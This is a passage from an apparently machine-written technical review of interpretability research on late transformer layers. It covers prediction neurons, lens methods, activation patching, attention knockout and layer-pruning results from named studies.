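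Prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common at roughly 85% of its depth. In the last tenth of the layers they become rarer, and suppression neurons outnumber them. Feed-forward outputs grow in later layers in all 16 models, so the final layers add a lot to the residual stream.

To see how these neurons work together, the researchers tried to predict from their activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single suppression neurons did about as well as the model itself, and groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. This fits the idea of an ensemble, in which many weak signals combine into one prediction. However, the result shows only that the neurons' activity contains information about the next token. Showing that the model's output depends on these neurons would require switching them off.

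To test sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating blocks from the upper half made the final predictions more certain. Repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also raised benchmark scores, so at least some of the added certainty was justified.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Lad and colleagues renamed the last stage "residual calibration" and called the whole account a hypothesis. The new name allows for changes that make a model less certain as well as more certain. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) likewise describes upper layers that correct the model's confidence after the prediction has formed.

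The boundaries between stages are approximate, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The third stage also includes more than refinement. If prediction neurons are most common at 85% of depth, much of the work of producing candidates happens in the last third of the layers, although under the refinement view the candidates should already be in place by then.

The four stages are consistent with late layers still attending to the prompt. In these models, attention becomes less focused on nearby tokens with depth. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), which covers models of up to 120 billion parameters, gives a similar account, *mix, compress, refine*, with broad mixing between tokens in the early layers, little mixing in the middle and selective refinement at the end. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same pattern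 in an ordinary transformer, where attention in the middle layers falls mostly on a few tokens, known as attention sinks, and suddenly spreads out again near the top. Attention weights alone don't prove that a model uses what it attends to, but this late spread would be unexpected if refinement took place entirely within one token's position.

### Why the last layer is not idle

The damage that Lad and colleagues measured suggests that the last layer matters. If it added almost nothing, skipping it would barely change the output, and swapping it with its neighbour would do little harm. The layer can be important even when it rarely changes the top token, as in the capitals example.

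However, the damage from skipping a layer is a poor measure of how much work that layer does. Later layers can partly make up for a missing middle layer, but only the output step follows the last layer. And if two adjacent layers normally counteract each other, skipping one leaves the other's contribution uncorrected, so some of the damage comes from the layer that remains.

A third complication is that a layer's output may contain a constant part, which is the same for every text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* warns that the rest of a network can come to rely on this constant. Skipping the layer removes it, so the model may fail partly because its output step receives a kind of vector it didn't receive in training. Replacing the layer's output with its average would keep the constant, but Lad and colleagues skipped layers entirely so that they could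 compare skipping with swapping.

The tuned lens paper also tested skipping each layer of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial. Skipping any other layer, including the last, barely raised the average loss. This is in tension with the sensitivity of the final layers, though the choice of measure may explain part of the difference. Average loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, while KL divergence reflects any change in the distribution. So it's safer to conclude that the last layers alter the output than that models always need them to predict well.

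### Gradual refinement or a sudden choice

Predictions appear to change less gradually on multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank the answer letters (A to D) after every layer of four models. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer jumped furthest up this ranking. Some layer must always have the largest jump, so the important finding is its size.

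On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy in three of the models changed as follows:

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Qwen fits the view that the late layers refine a finished choice, since the 11 layers above the jump add nothing to its accuracy. In Llama, the remaining layers add 17 percentage points, so they must change many answers. Granite fits the view least, because its choice first appears at 80% of depth, well inside the late layers. These gaps are large enough to be meaningful, although small differences would not be with only 100 questions per dataset.

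The decision layer stayed nearly the same across datasets and after fine-tuning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal take this as a sign that the architecture determines the decision layer. But fine-tuning starts from already trained weights, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the original training. The jump was also less sharp when the options were labeled with roman numerals instead of letters, which suggests that the jump partly reflects how the model produces the label.

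A sudden jump may also come after the model has computed the answer, at the layer where the logit lens can first read it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in two models with 32 billion parameters, a trained lens recovered the final token early, while the logit lens mostly failed until the last phase.

### What the final layers may give up

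If late layers specialise in the next token, their states might become less useful for anything else. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, for example to classify documents or group similar ones. They compared every layer of Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which fills in missing words using the text on both sides) and Mamba (which doesn't use attention).

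In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores unfairly favors the intermediate layers over the single last one, but that wouldn't explain why the best layer was so often near the middle in such different models.

This is consistent with late layers discarding general information to improve the next-token prediction. Suppose a document about football and a document about tax both break off where the next word is probably "the". Summaries of the two should differ, but representations used only to predict the next word can be similar. Haim and McNamee's finding that the angle between late-layer states increases with the difference between their predictions also supports this account, as does the decline in late-layer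 scores on Lad and colleagues' word-sense test.

The score can be lower even if the general information added earlier is still in the stream, because large late additions can dominate a comparison between whole vectors. A classifier trained to ignore those additions might still recover the topic.

The late states don't become simpler overall, either. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the states of a prompt's tokens spread out, using the entropy

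$$S = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th direction's share of the total spread. If all the states lie along one line, $S$ is zero. If they spread equally over ten directions, it is about 2.3. In Pythia-410M, this entropy was low in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The middle layers that gave the best summaries were therefore the more compressed ones. One explanation is that late layers make tokens more distinct from one another, since each position needs its own prediction.

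Image models provide a partial test of whether the training task causes the peak at intermediate layers. AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image from the previous ones, also gave its best results at intermediate layers, while four other image transformers kept improving up to the last layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence step by step causes the peak. But BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last, and BERT learns by filling in missing words, not by predicting text in order. Specialising in naming particular words at its output could be enough to make BERT's last layer worse at summarising. However, two of the four image models that kept improving, BEiT and MAE, also learn by filling in missing pieces, so this kind of training task doesn't always have that effect.

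## The view that late layers still take in context

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, call language models "early statistical guessers and late contextual integrators". That sounds like the reverse of attending to context first and consolidating it later. Their experiments give good evidence for the early guessing, but much less that late layers bring in context. Other researchers have tested this more directly by tracing a single number or name through the layers, and some found that late layers read it from the prompt.

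### From common words to fitting ones

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They ran the models on passages from English Wikipedia cut off at random points, and used the lens to get a provisional next token after every layer. They then sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia, where the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of all text.

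After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten tokens was the top guess more than 75% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common rose from about 10% of first-layer guesses to roughly 40% of final predictions.

One would expect this from a model that has little information about the text so far, since a word like "the" is the best guess without context. By the final layer, the model has replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses that came from the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those from outside the top 1,000.

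The pattern depends on the lens. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states. They also retrained the tuned lens with "the" counting a thousandth as much, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction.

Some predictions take more layers than others. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" and "a" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20. The order stays the same if one counts the last time a token moves into the top rank, so it can't be explained entirely by models predicting "the" by default in early layers and sometimes being right.

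The tokens of a factual answer also emerge at different layers. In Pythia, the first token of a three-token answer emerges around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. In an answer such as "New York City", "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text.

### What a changed prediction leaves open

None of these results shows when the context reached the vector. A late feed-forward step can add "Rome" to a vector that already holds "capital" and "Italy", but the lens would show the same change if a late attention head had copied information from "Italy" instead.

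"Late" is also relative here, because Gupta and colleagues mostly compare the first few layers with everything above them. They attribute the contextual inference behind nouns and verbs to the middle layers. Both points are compatible with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's view.

One of their experiments does intervene on the model. It uses two tasks, each with four worked examples in the prompt. In one task the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and in the other it answers exam questions by choosing A, B, C or D. They took the vector after a given layer at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it after the same layer at the answer position of an exam prompt.

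When they did this in the early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters. Above a transition point, it answered "positive" or "negative", although the prompt was an exam question. In three of the four models, the transition came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranks all the valid options above everything else. In Llama3-8B, the lens estimate was too late, partly because "neutral", which isn't an option, ranked among the top candidates for the sentiment task.

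After an early patch, the remaining layers must have recovered the task from the exam prompt, because the inserted vector came from a different prompt. After a late patch, they did not recover the task, even though the question and four examples were still available. This favours the view that the model takes in context first, and it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "late contextual integrators".

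But the patch tests only which set of answers the model chooses from. The choice within the set happens later. On exam questions, the lens shows the top candidate switching repeatedly among the letters, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment, "positive" leads on average until the last layer. The final choice could depend on information that the late layers take from the question or on information already at the answer position. Patching between two exam questions with different correct letters could test this. If the model still gave the right letter for the question in its prompt, the layers above the patch must have used information from that question.

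### Following a supplied number

Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis ran a close equivalent with arithmetic in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Each of their prompts contains a problem and an answer from a user or a tool. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. They looked for wrong answers that the model already tended to give on its own, then ran each prompt twice, once with that wrong answer and once with a different number as a control.

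Their measure is the margin between the error and the truth in the model's output:

$$M = \log p(\text{error}) - \log p(\text{truth}).$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this margin averaged 9.95 with the error in the prompt, 2.09 with the control number, and 2.99 with no number supplied. The model thus leaned towards its usual mistake in all three cases, but much more strongly when the prompt contained that mistake.

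Kawada and Kellis then took hidden states from the control run and inserted them into the run that contained the error, either at the source position, where the number appears, or at the answer position. The table gives the average margin after each patch. A value near 9.95 means the patch changed nothing, and a value near 2.09 means it had the same effect as changing the number in the prompt.

| Patch after layer | At the source position | At the answer position |
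|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 9.97 |
| 23 | 4.76 | 9.07 |
| 26 | 8.26 | 6.78 |
| 31 | 9.65 | 3.36 |

Up to layer 17, patching the source position completely replaced the number. After that, its effect declined and the effect of patching the answer position grew, until the two were equal at layer 25.25 of 32 (interpolated), or 79% of the model's depth. In Qwen3-8B, they became equal near layer 29 of 36, or 81%.

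The figures for layer 26 are the most informative about late layers. That patch replaced the state at the answer position with one from a run without the error. If the last six layers took in nothing from other positions, the margin would have ended at 2.09. It ended at 6.78, about 60% of the way back to 9.95, and only attention to the rest of the prompt could have raised it. Even a patch after layer 31 left the margin at 3.36, so the last layer was apparently still adding something from other tokens.

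Much of this probably came from tokens between the number and the answer, rather than from the number itself. Patching the source position after layer 26 lowered the margin by only 1.7. By then, the tokens in between had probably picked up copies of the number that the late layers could read. The two effects can't simply be added, however, because information that is already in both places remains after either patch.

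This shows that late layers can supply the number when the answer position lacks it. In a normal run, the answer position has already received some information about the number by layer 26, so part of what the late layers read may be redundant.

### How far the handoff reaches the answer

Kawada and Kellis selected the 108 arithmetic problems behind these averages for "behavioral disagreement", so the problems are not a representative sample. They did so because the margin is a poor predictor of behaviour on ordinary items. Across a broader set, the margin's correlation with whether the model gave the supplied error was only 0.12 in absolute value, compared with 0.30 on the 108 problems and 0.56 on the 60 used for Qwen. The evidence for the handoff is therefore clear for probabilities on selected problems but weaker for answers in general.

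Patching the answer position also rarely reversed the model's preference. It put the truth ahead of the error at any layer in only 19% of the problems, typically when the patch was at around layer 30 or 31. The control run explains much of this low rate. It also favoured the error, by 2.09 on average, so even a perfect replacement would leave the error ahead in many of the problems. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that the answer position matters little.

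The number also arrives after the model has largely formed its own preference. Using the logit lens, Kawada and Kellis found that the relative ranking of the model's usual error and the correct answer had settled by about layer 24 in 82% of problems. Including that error in the prompt then strengthened a candidate that was often already ahead. The layers that do this refine an existing prediction, but they take in context while doing so.

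### Blocking attention to the number

Patching shows that a state matters without showing which attention connections carry the information. For that, Kawada and Kellis used attention knockout, which sets a token's attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity so that its weight becomes zero:

$$s_{ij} := -\infty \quad \Rightarrow \quad \alpha_{ij} = 0.$$

Heads can still read all the other tokens, so this is much more selective than skipping the attention step.

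Blocking all later tokens from attending to the supplied number in layers 20 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average log probability of the error from −0.58 (56%) to −2.01 (13%). With no number in the prompt, it was −2.90 (about 6%). Blocking attention to randomly chosen question tokens in the same layers changed the log probability by only 0.005. Direct attention to the number in those nine layers therefore accounts for roughly 60% of its effect on the log probability.

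Knockouts in similar bands, between 62% and 88% of depth, removed 39% to 71% of the effect in five models, though only three of those estimates clearly differ from zero. A knockout in Qwen3-8B lowered the error's log probability 3.4 times as much as leaving the number out did, so some of that drop must come from damage to processing unrelated to the number.

The results also depended on which tokens were blocked from attending to the number. When all later tokens were blocked, blocking in the early layers did more harm than blocking in layers 20 to 28. When only the answer position was blocked, layers 20 to 28 mattered more, and in a repeat with 120 new problems, blocking in the early layers had no clear effect. Early attention seems to spread the number to many tokens, while the answer position reads it mainly in layers 20 to 28.

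This is the best evidence here that late layers take in context, though the band starts slightly before the last third. The knockout alone can't show how much of the effect comes from layers 20 and 21, but the patches help because they show that the answer position still takes in a great deal after layer 26.

### When information takes a detour

A knockout can also miss late reading, because other tokens may already carry the blocked content. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this in a model that answers questions about images, where the punctuation and instructions after a question pass the question's content to the answer position.

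Kawada and Kellis ran into the same difficulty with systems of linear equations. The answer was 13 tokens long, and the text before it contained later copies of the supplied values. Blocking the original location removed only 2.5% of the supplied answer's effect in Llama and 24% in Qwen. Taken alone, the Llama figure would suggest that late layers had stopped reading the prompt.

The information that late layers read also depends on processing in earlier layers. In one test, the prompt attributed the supplied number to an unrelated problem but kept it in the same place in the sentence. Llama then gave that number as its answer in 33% of cases, down from 86%. Some layers must have linked the number to its problem before the answer position read it. The model thus seems to integrate context at least twice, first when it connects the number to the rest of its sentence and again when the answer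 position reads it. In Qwen, however, the number's probability rose more when the prompt attributed it to the unrelated problem.

Copying names appears to work in a similar way. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports two kinds of intervention on Qwen3-8B, one that isolates a small window of layers and one that cuts single attention connections. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model were necessary and sufficient for extracting the name. The first half helped only indirectly, by attending consistently to the same token position. The two groups might lie partly outside the last third of the model, since the second half of its 36 layers starts at about layer 18.

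By contrast, blocking the late layers' access to trigger words that make a model change language had no effect. The difference may be because a number or a name has to be reproduced exactly, token by token, while "answer in French" is a general instruction that the answer position can take in before the late layers. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of information in the same model with the same knockout, so this explanation remains a guess.

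### Negation and sarcasm in GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) tested context that changes a word's meaning instead of supplying an answer. Hatua used the smallest GPT-2 and numbers its 12 layers from 0 to 11. The test set has 8,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail affecting their sentiment. One pair contrasts "nice" with "not nice", and another contrasts a haunting horror film with a haunting romantic comedy.

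Hatua replaced activations from one sentence with those from the other, one layer at a time. To measure the effect, Hatua trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative sentiment using the model's final-layer states, and recorded how far each replacement moved the classifier's output. The classifier was 95% accurate on the final-layer states.

Hatua concludes that GPT-2 integrates most context in its late layers. Of the 14 or 15 types of change (the paper gives both totals), eight had their largest effect at layer 11, including negation and sarcasm, and the rest peaked in layers 0 to 2. None peaked in the middle layers (4 to 7), where Hatua had expected the effects of context to be largest.

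The peak at layer 11 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the classifier reads the output of the same layer. Suppose the model has fully combined "not" and "nice" by layer 5. The state at layer 11 still contains the result, so replacing that state gives the classifier almost the same input it would get from the other sentence. A patch at layer 5 passes through six more layers, where attention can mix in information from unpatched states. The effect can therefore be largest at layer 11 no matter which layer combined the words.

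The totals fit this explanation. The total effect across all types of change grew steadily from layer to layer, with 15% of it in the first four layers, 39% in the middle four and 46% in the last four. Some of the changes also have little to do with context, such as the type that replaces a word like "incredible" with "abysmal".

A more useful measurement in the same paper is how much the effect of swapping a sentiment word varied with the sentence around it. The effect hardly varied in layers 0 to 3 (0.038 on Hatua's scale), but varied about nine times as much in layers 4 to 11. Context therefore seems to start influencing these words about a third of the way up. Because the second figure combines eight layers, it doesn't show whether the influence keeps growing towards the top.

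### How sensitivity to context changes with depth

Several researchers have measured how strongly the states or predictions at each layer reflect the context. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) compared provisional predictions from 14 models with those of a bigram model, which sees only the preceding word, and OPT-66B, the most accurate model they studied. They compared the surprisal of each word, which is its negative log probability. In deeper layers, the surprisals resembled the bigram model's less (similarity correlated with depth at −0.92) and OPT-66B's more (0.95).

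They also tested how well surprisals from different layers predict human reading times. In the maze task, readers see two possible continuations of a sentence and pick the one that makes sense, which requires more use of context than ordinary reading. Late layers predicted response times in this task best. For one set of sentences, surprisals from the last fifth of the layers improved the prediction about nine times as much as those from the first fifth. Early layers were better at predicting how long readers looked at a word in newspaper text.

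These results show that context influences the prediction more and more up to the last layer. However, the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so its predictions would move somewhat closer to those of an accurate model anyway. Like those of Gupta and colleagues, the results also leave open whether late layers take in new context, since a layer can make a prediction more contextual by processing information that earlier layers gathered.

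Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, varied how far information had to travel. Bogdan trained classifiers to tell from a model's states whether two things named in a short phrase, such as a church and an organ, were related. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the classifiers did best at around layers 8 to 12. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the phrase and trained the classifiers on the state at the filler's last word, they still did much better than chance, but the best layers were deeper.

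Putting filler before the phrase made almost no difference, so the shift seems to come from the distance rather than the length of the text. This fits a suggestion by Csordás and colleagues that attention to the previous five tokens declines with depth because higher layers may be attending to more distant tokens, or to a broader set of them, rather than taking in less. The shift to deeper layers doesn't necessarily reach the late ones, though. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the information from before the filler was clearest at around layer 35, below the middle of the model.

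Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found the strongest signs of context in the top third of the layers, but they use "context" to mean a hidden rule. Their models were given nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq", chose "left" or "right" for each, and were told whether the choice was correct. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. Because they reversed together, a model could use a single mistake to update its answers for every word.

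In runs where the models managed this, a classifier could identify the current rule from the top third of the layers with 92% accuracy, compared with 84% in other runs. The lower layers already distinguished the nonsense words almost perfectly. Zeng and Wang also trained models to represent the rule in a more regular way. After a reversal, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when they did this in the top third of the layers, but only 5 points higher when they did it in the bottom third.

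So the top layers seem to matter for using the rule. But no single token states the rule, so the model has to infer it from a series of choices and outcomes. Middle layers could collect those outcomes, and later layers could then work out the rule at the answer position, which would be consolidation as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe it.

Other measurements favour the middle layers, or give different answers for different models:

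- *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measures how much added context turns the direction in which a model represents whether a statement is true. In all four models, the change was greatest in the early layers and smallest in the middle. In the late layers it levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and the dataset.
- *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) covers a version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned with eight relevant documents in its prompts. The model learned to attend more to the documents, and most of the increase was in the middle layers.
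- *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on attention heads that respond when the examples in a prompt are corrupted. In two 8B Llama models these heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, but in Qwen2.5 models they were in the middle to late layers.

Tan and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about raw attention in late layers. In the errors they traced, the opening token's share of the contributions rose from about 0.15 in the early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 in the late ones. Because that token comes before the rest of the prompt, it can't contain any information about what follows, so a late head can attend heavily to it without taking in any context.

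### Three boundaries on one scale

The experiments on consolidation and on supplied numbers place the boundary at different layers. In the models with 32 layers, they compare as follows:

| Layer | Test | Task | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 | Freezing earlier tokens | Capitals, short sums | Earlier tokens no longer need processing |
| About 21 | Swapping the country | Capitals | The answer stops following the source position |
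| About 25 | Patching two positions | Arithmetic with a supplied number | The answer position starts to matter more than the source position |

The first two come from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz and the third from Kawada and Kellis. Layers 16 and 21 are easy to reconcile, even for one question, because freezing leaves "Italy" available. Attention at the question mark can still draw on it until about layer 21, so swapping the country at layer 18 still changes the answer.

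The gap between layers 21 and 25 is partly due to different definitions of the boundary. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz looked for the point where the answer no longer changes, while Kawada and Kellis looked for the point where two effects are equal. In the arithmetic experiment, the source position had full control up to layer 17, lost its lead at layer 25 and still had a slight effect at layer 31, so any of these three layers could be called the boundary.

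Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. On the capitals, a swap in the top third of the layers didn't change the answer. On the arithmetic problems, replacing the number after layer 23 still removed about two thirds of its effect. The number seems to reach the answer position later than the country does, although the models differ and probabilities can reveal influences too small to change an answer. The boundaries Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found also vary with the task, reaching layer 30 for freezing Mistral on SQuAD.

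One could test this account by repeating Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's manipulations on the arithmetic prompts. Freezing the earlier tokens at layer 16 should preserve much of the supplied number's effect, if later layers can use the number in its frozen form. Replacing those tokens with noise after layer 21 should remove most of that effect, because in these prompts much of the information from earlier tokens reaches the answer position only after that layer.

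## The view that the second half of the network is underused

Some researchers see refinement in the late layers as a sign that models use their depth badly. They argue that if the prediction is roughly in place by the middle of the network, a better model would use the remaining layers to bring in more context and combine intermediate results. Their evidence comes partly from removing late layers and partly from measuring how little these layers affect the rest of the computation.

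### Removing layers outright

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of adjacent layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. To find the block that did the least, they measured the angle between the state that enters a block and the state that leaves it. For a block of $n$ layers above layer $l$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\!\left( \frac{h^l \cdot h^{l+n}}{\|h^l\|\,\|h^{l+n}\|} \right).$$

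This distance is 0 if the block leaves the state's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns the state by a right angle. They computed it at the last token of each text, the only token whose state can depend on the whole text, and averaged it over many texts. For each block size, they removed the block with the smallest distance and joined the layers on either side. In a 32-layer model, for example, if layers 21 to 28 are removed, layer 29 reads the output of layer 20. If the distance was small, that input points in nearly the same direction as the one layer 29 normally receives.

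The smallest distances were mostly deep in the network. But blocks that included the final layer had distances at or near the maximum, so Gromov and colleagues advise against ever removing that layer.

They then repaired the models with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text. They trained small matrices added to the feed-forward steps and left the original weights fixed.

Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly level and then fell sharply to 25%, the score for guessing. Accuracy fell after they removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45–55% in the Llama-2 models.

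In the repaired models, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A model can therefore lose the ability to answer exam questions with little change in its average next-token loss, presumably because few tokens in ordinary text depend on that ability.

Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suggest that the deeper layers matter for reasoning but are not essential for storing knowledge, and they suspect that current training makes poor use of these layers.

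A simpler rule, which always removes the deepest layers except the last, did much worse before fine-tuning but nearly as well after it. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning repairs the connection between the remaining layers and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. But fine-tuning might also let the remaining layers take over work that the removed ones did. The MMLU results therefore show that a model can do without many of its deeper layers, but not that these layers did nothing.

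### How much each layer changes the stream

Csordás and colleagues studied what the layers do in intact models. Deeper models generally perform better, and among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after they accounted for width. They asked whether the extra layers make new kinds of computation possible or only divide the same computation into smaller steps.

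Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They repeated the main ones on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3, and added the OLMo 2 family in the final version of the paper. Unless they state otherwise, each result comes from ten GSM8K problems. That is a small sample from one kind of text, although each problem contains many tokens and most of the models gave similar results.

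As before, let $F_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream. Two quantities describe how this addition relates to what is already there:

$$r_l = \frac{\|F_l\|}{\|h^{l-1}\|}, \qquad c_l = \frac{F_l \cdot h^{l-1}}{\|F_l\|\,\|h^{l-1}\|}.$$

The first, $r_l$, is the size of the update relative to the stream. An update of length 10 at a right angle to a stream of length 20 turns the stream by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a stream of length 100 by only 6 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and grows again only in the last few layers.

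The drop is largest for the attention steps, as expected if late layers bring in less context. But a small update can change an answer if it points in the right direction. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same drop, yet in Kawada and Kellis's patching experiments, its last six layers restored more than half of the effect of a supplied number.

The drop is also less general than the Llama results suggest. In the Qwen 3 models, the later layers' contributions drop less, especially in the 14B model. Unlike all the other models, Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

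The second quantity, $c_l$, is the cosine similarity between the update and the stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing something from the stream, a value near zero as writing something new, and a positive value as strengthening what is already there. The value is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative until it abruptly turns positive near the middle of the network. All the models they tested show a similar pattern.

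This suggests that the second half mainly strengthens existing features, but a positive cosine doesn't rule out new ones. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (1, 5). The cosine is about 0.2, which counts as strengthening, even though most of the update is in a direction the stream didn't contain. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses new features when a layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

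### What later layers and later tokens use

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what the layers above it added. With $\bar{F}_l$ for what layer $l$ adds when the model skips a lower layer $s$, the effect is

$$E_{s \to l} = \frac{\|F_l - \bar{F}_l\|}{\|F_l\|}.$$

The reported value is the largest effect across all tokens and prompts, since a layer might matter only rarely. Even this effect was small, which makes the result more convincing.

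Skipping a layer at every token greatly changed what later layers added if the skipped layer was in the first half of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those additions much less, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

Skipping a layer can change the prediction without changing the updates that later layers make, because the output step reads the sum of all the updates. Suppose layers 50 and 60 each correct the prediction without using the other's result. Layer 50 raises the score for "Rome" by 1, and layer 60 lowers the score for "Milan" by 1. Skipping layer 50 leaves layer 60's update unchanged, but "Rome" ends up with a lower score.

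If late layers work this independently, the information they need must already be in the residual stream when the second half begins. Csordás and colleagues therefore suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck.

A second experiment skipped a layer only at tokens up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later layers at those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. It also affected the predictions at those tokens much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

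The architecture forces layers to have little influence on later tokens only near the top of the network. In an 80-layer model, the 39 layers above layer 41 could use its output when they process later tokens, but they barely do so as a result of training. This fits the refinement view, because adjustments to one token's prediction are of little use to other tokens. The logit lens also supports this view, since its predictions start to approach the final one at about the depth where layers lose their influence on later tokens.

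However, the text stayed the same in these experiments. When a model generates text, the late layers help determine the next word, and every later token can depend on that word. If a late layer changes "12" to "14" in the middle of a calculation, the rest of the answer may change too. The finding therefore applies only to what late layers pass on through hidden states.

*POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on complete benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every prompt token except the final one skipped the last 10 of 32 layers. The final prompt token and all answer tokens went through the whole network. Without retraining, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 79.7% to 77.3%, and the average over eight benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 68.5. By contrast, a method that removes a quarter of the layers for all tokens reduced GSM8K accuracy to 0.4%.

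As with freezing, the answer's tokens could still attend to the prompt in the late layers, using keys and values that He and colleagues computed from the state below the skipped block. When they left out these keys and values in another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.5% to 2.1%.

This collapse doesn't show that the late layers needed the prompt's content, because the change also removed the opening token, which Oh and colleagues had left visible.

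He and colleagues also varied how much of Qwen3-VL-8B they skipped for the prompt:

| Layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

The answers to HotpotQA questions depend on several documents. Skipping the last third of the layers for the prompt did little harm, but skipping the last half cut the score nearly in half. The layers just above the middle therefore do some processing of the prompt's tokens that the model needs to answer correctly. This effect hardly shows up on GSM8K, so ten GSM8K problems are weak evidence for a claim about the whole second half.

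Engineers already use related shortcuts. *TokenGate* (2026) describes several methods that rank the prompt's tokens partway up the network and send only the highest-ranked ones to the upper layers.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

Even if late layers do little on easy text, a model might use them on harder problems. A question with several steps should require more depth if the model answers it in a single pass, because each step needs the result of the one before. To answer "Who is the mother of the author of *Emma*?", for example, a model could identify Jane Austen in one layer and look up her mother in a later one.

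Csordás and colleagues looked for step-by-step computation by erasing tokens at different depths. They replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state and checked how much the answer changed. This shows roughly how far up the network that token still affects the answer. If the model worked through a calculation step by step, the numbers for later steps should matter until higher layers. In an arithmetic example, however, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network. The pattern was less clear in an example with two steps of factual recall, but the second half of the network again had little effect.

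For a more systematic test, they computed a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

If layer 10 has an importance of 3, layer 30 an importance of 1 and all other layers none, the score is 15. If the importance of layer 30 rises to 3, the score rises to 20. Csordás and colleagues calculated this score for five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for questions from MQuAKE that chain different numbers of facts. They used 20 examples per level and found that the score did not increase with difficulty.

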